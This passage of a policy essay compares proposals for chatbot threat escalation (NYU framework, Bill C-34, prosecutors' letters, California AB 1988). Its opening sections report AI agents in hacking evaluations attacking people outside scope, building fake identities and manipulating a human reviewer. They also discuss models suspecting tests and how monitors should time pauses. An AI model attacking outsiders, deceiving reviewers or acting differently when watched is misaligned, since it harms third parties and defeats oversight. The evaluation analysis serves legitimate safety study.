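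If Mythos 5 did believe the maintainer was simulated, it arguably did not intend to harm a real person. In a criminal trial, that mistake could decide the verdict, as it would for Yaffe's traveller, who takes someone else's suitcase by mistake. But the suitcase's owner would still want someone to stop him from leaving with it, and the maintainer needed protection regardless of what the model believed.

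### How early to stop an attack

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how far each would go against people outside the exercise. The attacks typically had five stages: the agent investigated an outside target, developed an attack, created a fake identity, influenced a human reviewer and tried to deliver malicious code. Mythos and Opus, discussed below, are Claude models.

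| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
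| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might have attacked if the attack had been easier. The newer Claude models' low scores may also be misleading, since those models more often suspected that the exercise was testing their behaviour. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning invented results, so its score of 32% is also hard to interpret.

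All eight models, including Opus 5.5, frequently investigated outside targets, but Opus 5.5 never went on to develop an attack. Investigation alone is therefore a poor reason to halt an agent, though it may justify reminding the agent what is in scope. Developing an attack on someone outside the exercise is much stronger evidence. It has not yet affected anyone outside, so this is a good time to pause the agent and ask a person whether the target is allowed. Creating a fake identity is the first stage that affects the outside world, and a monitor should halt the agent there at the latest. In the real incident, an operator who paused the agent at the development stage would have stopped Mythos 5 before the maintainer had any malicious code to review.

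How readily an operator should pause an agent also depends on the agent's task. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about 21% of its runs at UK AISI, so about 96% of the monitor's alarms on those runs would be correct. Anthropic's scan found one serious incident in every 120 million transcripts, most of which probably offered no chance to attack anyone. At that rate, only about one alarm in 1.3 million would be correct. An operator can therefore act on slight suspicion when an agent has a hacking task and an open internet connection, but should have much stronger evidence before interrupting one that is tidying a spreadsheet.

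## What rules could govern early intervention?

The main proposals would all let a company act on a user's apparent intent long before the user had done anything a court would consider an attempt. They differ most on when the company should call the police, and they give a wrongly suspected user few ways to challenge the company's decision.

### A framework between 988 and 911

The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises rules proposed by New York University's Center on Tech Policy for cases that fall between the US suicide and crisis line (988) and the emergency number (911). A company would refer a user to the police, after human review, for a credible, specific and imminent threat of serious violence. If the conversation was worrying but not clearly illegal, the company would choose its own response. It could also direct a user in crisis to 988.

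Each company would have to write and publish a policy on violent planning. It would be accountable for following that policy in good faith but would have no general duty to monitor. This rule removes much of the incentive to report everybody, but it could also protect a company that faithfully follows a weak policy, unless the law sets a minimum standard.

### What Bill C-34 requires

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) has stricter rules for the conversation but is looser about the police. When a user expresses violent intent, section 51 requires an immediate interruption, and the chatbot must direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. The intention need not be credible or imminent, and nobody has to review the message first.

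Section 17 requires a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to publish guidelines on when companies "should notify" the RCMP. The guidelines would apply to content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold resembles the reasonable suspicion American police need for a street stop, and it is much weaker than the three conditions in the NYU framework. The Commission could recommend reports in narrower circumstances, since it must take privacy and freedom of expression into account. The bill does not list following the guidelines as a duty for chatbot companies, so a company that ignored them would not clearly be breaking the law.

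Each company would also send the Commission a digital safety plan and publish a version of it. The plan must give the company's criteria for police reports, if it has any, along with the number of reports and the agencies that received them. The company must also tell the Commission the circumstances of each report, but leave them out of the public version. Researchers accredited by the Commission to study company data could not see them either. Canadians would therefore learn how many reports OpenAI made to the police, but would not have the details needed to judge whether those reports were justified.

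The bill requires companies to give users a tool to report a chatbot that fails to respond to a threat, but not one that interrupts a conversation by mistake. A novelist whose conversation was wrongly interrupted could complain to the contact person each company must appoint, or to the Commission, but the bill does not entitle her to a new decision. Social media users get notice, a chance to respond and a second decision when a company removes a post as suspected child abuse material or a non-consensual intimate image. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, notes that the bill creates no general right to sue platforms over online harms.

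C-34 is not yet law. The government introduced it on 10 June 2026, and Marc Miller, the minister responsible, testified before the heritage committee on 1 December. Geist testified the same day and raised the many issues that the bill leaves to later regulations (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). OpenMedia, a digital rights group, had already asked the committee to make the Commission more independent and to build rights protections into the safety plans (Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*). By 5 December, the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so Miller will largely decide which amendments pass.

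The guidelines on calling the police will come later, because the Commission does not exist yet. Geist (2026) reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that a Conservative MP cited government estimates of 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the Commission and issue rules. The guidelines will probably not appear before 2028.

### American prosecutors and a Californian pause

On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to request five safeguards against gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They want chatbots to withhold information such as how to build an untraceable gun. If a user shows an interest in firearms along with violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot should enter a "crisis protocol" that the user cannot undo by calling the conversation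 role play. Companies should have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team. They should also publish their firearm policies in one place and audit them for as long as the service runs. The letters have no legal force. The effect of the safeguards would depend largely on which threats count as serious.

California's proposed PAUSE Act sets out a more gradual response. The April version, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), covers companion chatbots, a category that can include ChatGPT. If a user credibly expressed an intent or desire to harm anyone, the chatbot would first give a warning. If the user did so again within 72 hours, it would stop replying until a human moderator had read the statement in context, decided what to do and recorded why. The moderator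 could end the pause, close the account or alert the authorities. The company could not describe the pause as a punishment or give the user an assessment of how dangerous they were. The bill had passed the Assembly and reached the Senate by 21 May 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026).

| Proposal | Who decides on a police report | Evidence needed | What the company publishes | Who checks |
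|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU framework | The company, after human review | A credible, specific and imminent threat | Its escalation policy | Whoever enforces the good-faith standard |
| Bill C-34 | The company, guided by the regulator | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | Its criteria and the number of reports | The Digital Safety Commission |
| Prosecutors' letters | The company, after human review | A serious threat | Its firearm policies | Auditors |
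| California's AB 1988 | A human moderator at the company | Whatever the company's policy requires | Its policy | A state office that receives annual reports, and injured people who sue |

### Safeguards and what they cost

Requiring evidence beyond a single message would protect people like the 13-year-old in Tennessee whom police arrested over a joke. It would also slow the response, so the rule needs an exception for immediate danger, such as when a user writes that he is outside a school with a rifle. The extra evidence should also be of a different kind. Ten angry messages about a manager mostly repeat one another, but a question about when she leaves work adds new information. California's bill accepts a second statement of the same kind, which is weaker corroboration.

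Human review guards against software that mistakes fiction for a real plan, but it reduces privacy and takes time. Anthropic's report about the threat to its chief executive took nearly four days. Under California's version, a chatbot could stop replying to a suicidal user until a moderator was free, though the screen would show the number for the 988 crisis line. A reasonable compromise would let software give cautious answers immediately but require a person to review the case, within a deadline, before a ban or referral.

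A chance to explain or withdraw helps when the monitor has misunderstood the user or the user has dropped the plan. Some American states excuse people who abandon an attempted crime, and a company has even less reason to hold an abandoned plan against someone who only talked about it. California's first warning gives the user that chance, although it also alerts a real planner. The prosecutors' crisis protocol largely removes that chance, understandably, because the Tumbler Ridge attacker reportedly got around ChatGPT's safeguards by calling a question hypothetical. The best solution is probably to send the user's explanation to a human reviewer, who can clear the account, but not to release details about weapons because of it. The novelist would then keep her account, though she would lose some detail.

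Mistakes may never be corrected if users are not told about an action and cannot appeal it. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* calls for complaints, appeals and human review, with deadlines for a response. Telling a user about a pause or ban reveals little, because the user will notice it anyway. But immediate notice of a police referral could lead someone planning an attack to hide his gun or attack sooner. Bill C-34 bars social media companies from mentioning police reports when they notify users about flagged posts, but it has no matching rule for chatbots. A company could delay notice of a referral for, say, 90 days, then tell the user unless the police objected. An appeal that late could not undo a police visit, but the company could tell the police it had been wrong.

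Old suspicions should also expire. Chicago's police kept using risk scores that were years out of date, and a chatbot company could do the same with a flag from somebody's worst week. Suppose an innocent user makes an alarming remark four times a year, at random moments. The chance that another follows within 72 hours of any one remark is

1 − exp(−4 × 3/365) ≈ 3%

If remarks counted for a year, the chance would be 98%. A planner who makes such remarks every two days on average has a 78% chance of making another within 72 hours, so the short window separates the two fairly well. But a planner who waits four days between remarks never triggers the pause. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the ban, when a short-lived flag would have expired. Flags for angry remarks could expire within weeks, while a stated plan to kill a particular person could stay on record much longer.

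Published error rates would show whether a monitor was harming too many innocent people. Bill C-34 would make companies assess how well their crisis measures work, but it does not specifically require them to count needless interruptions. The omission is strange because when the Commission judges labels on realistic AI-generated images, it must consider how well the company avoids labelling real images by mistake. An independent auditor could start by reading a random sample of closed police referrals. If ten out of 50 were unfounded, the true share would probably lie between about 11% and 33%. Publishing that range would reveal almost nothing about how the monitor works, but the auditor would have to read private chats and the police would have to disclose what they found.

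### One case in five stages

Tom, a fictional user, has just lost his warehouse job. Over six weeks, his messages to a chatbot become more alarming. The table assumes that every proposal applies to him and that each message comes more than 72 hours after the last.

| What Tom writes | NYU framework | Bill C-34 | Prosecutors' letters | California's AB 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wishes everyone at the warehouse were dead | The company chooses its response, perhaps suggesting 988 | No duty to interrupt | No crisis protocol, because he has not mentioned guns | Perhaps a warning |
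| He asks how the gunman in a past workplace shooting got his weapons | The company chooses its response | No duty to interrupt | Crisis protocol, if his earlier wish counts as violent intent | Probably no new step |
| He says he will kill his former manager, and names her | The company chooses its response, as nothing suggests the attack is imminent | The chatbot must interrupt, and guidelines could recommend a police report | Crisis protocol, human review and probably a referral | A warning, and the company's policy may allow a report |
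| He says he has bought a rifle | A police referral only if the reviewer considers the threat imminent | The chatbot must interrupt if he repeats his intention, and the case for a report is stronger | A referral | Perhaps another warning, and the company's policy may allow a report |
| He says he will do it on Friday | A police referral | The chatbot must interrupt, and guidelines would almost certainly recommend a report | A referral | A warning, and the company's policy may allow a report |

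Tom's first message could bring a warning in Los Angeles and nothing in Toronto, because California's bill covers a "desire" to harm others while C-34 requires an "intention". A mild warning would do him little harm, but millions of people say such things about their workplaces.

The proposals disagree most once he has named his manager as a target. C-34 requires the chatbot to stop immediately, and its weak standard of suspicion would probably allow guidelines that recommend calling the RCMP. A strict reading of the NYU framework would keep the police out until the threat was imminent. The prosecutors would probably want a referral, but it could go to a crisis team rather than the police. That seems the best first step while he has a target but no known weapon.

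Waiting is much harder to defend once Tom has mentioned a rifle. He may have made it up, as the Florida man who threatened his former girlfriend may have done, but the police, unlike the company, can ask him about it. Tom could kill his manager before mentioning a date. And if he had written "in March" in October, the date would have made the threat less imminent, though no less serious.

Suppose he mentions the rifle, then writes that he never bought it and was only venting. The prosecutors' protocol would still apply, a moderator in California could take the retraction into account, and C-34 does not address retractions. The company should probably still make the report and include the retraction, because someone who had a real plan and got scared would write much the same message as someone who was joking and got embarrassed.

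### Penalties and thresholds

Penalties could make companies overreact. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), penalties under C-34 could reach $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and criminal fines for the most serious offences could reach $20 million or 5%. Neilson argues in the Epoch Times that section 51 will force companies to monitor everything, because no system can find the threatening conversations without examining many lawful ones. He is right that something must read each message, but the chatbot already does that to reply.

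His prediction that companies will send more false alarms to the police has less support in the bill's text. The bill requires interruptions but only provides for guidance on police reports, so needless interruptions are the more direct risk. Suppose a missed threat carries a 1% chance of a $10 million penalty, and a needless interruption costs the company $1 in goodwill. The company does best by interrupting whenever the chance that the intention is real exceeds about one in 100,000. If each needless interruption cost $50, the threshold would rise to about one in 2,000. The actual incentive is probably weaker, because a company that took reasonable care has a due diligence defence.

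Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* makes a similar argument about lawsuits. It predicts that companies will push the 988 crisis line on people who never mentioned suicide, or cut conversations off. The NYU framework's good-faith standard handles this problem better than a fine for each missed threat would.

Vague thresholds leave users unsure what will trigger intervention. Hanson found that none of the recent state laws on companion chatbots sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation. The New Republic criticizes OpenAI's threat categories for being much vaguer about lone actors. The terms "credible" and "imminent" in the NYU framework would create much the same uncertainty.

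Precise thresholds help planners stay below them. Tom could leave out the date, or wait 73 hours before his next threat. But a planner who never identifies the building cannot get help with its doors and guards, and some people, like the Florida man, don't try to evade anything. The case for precision is strongest for police referrals, where a mistake does the most harm to an innocent user. Companies could publish worked examples like Tom's for referrals and keep the triggers for cautious answers flexible. A regulator could see the remaining detail in confidence, as the Commission would with the unpublished parts of a safety plan.
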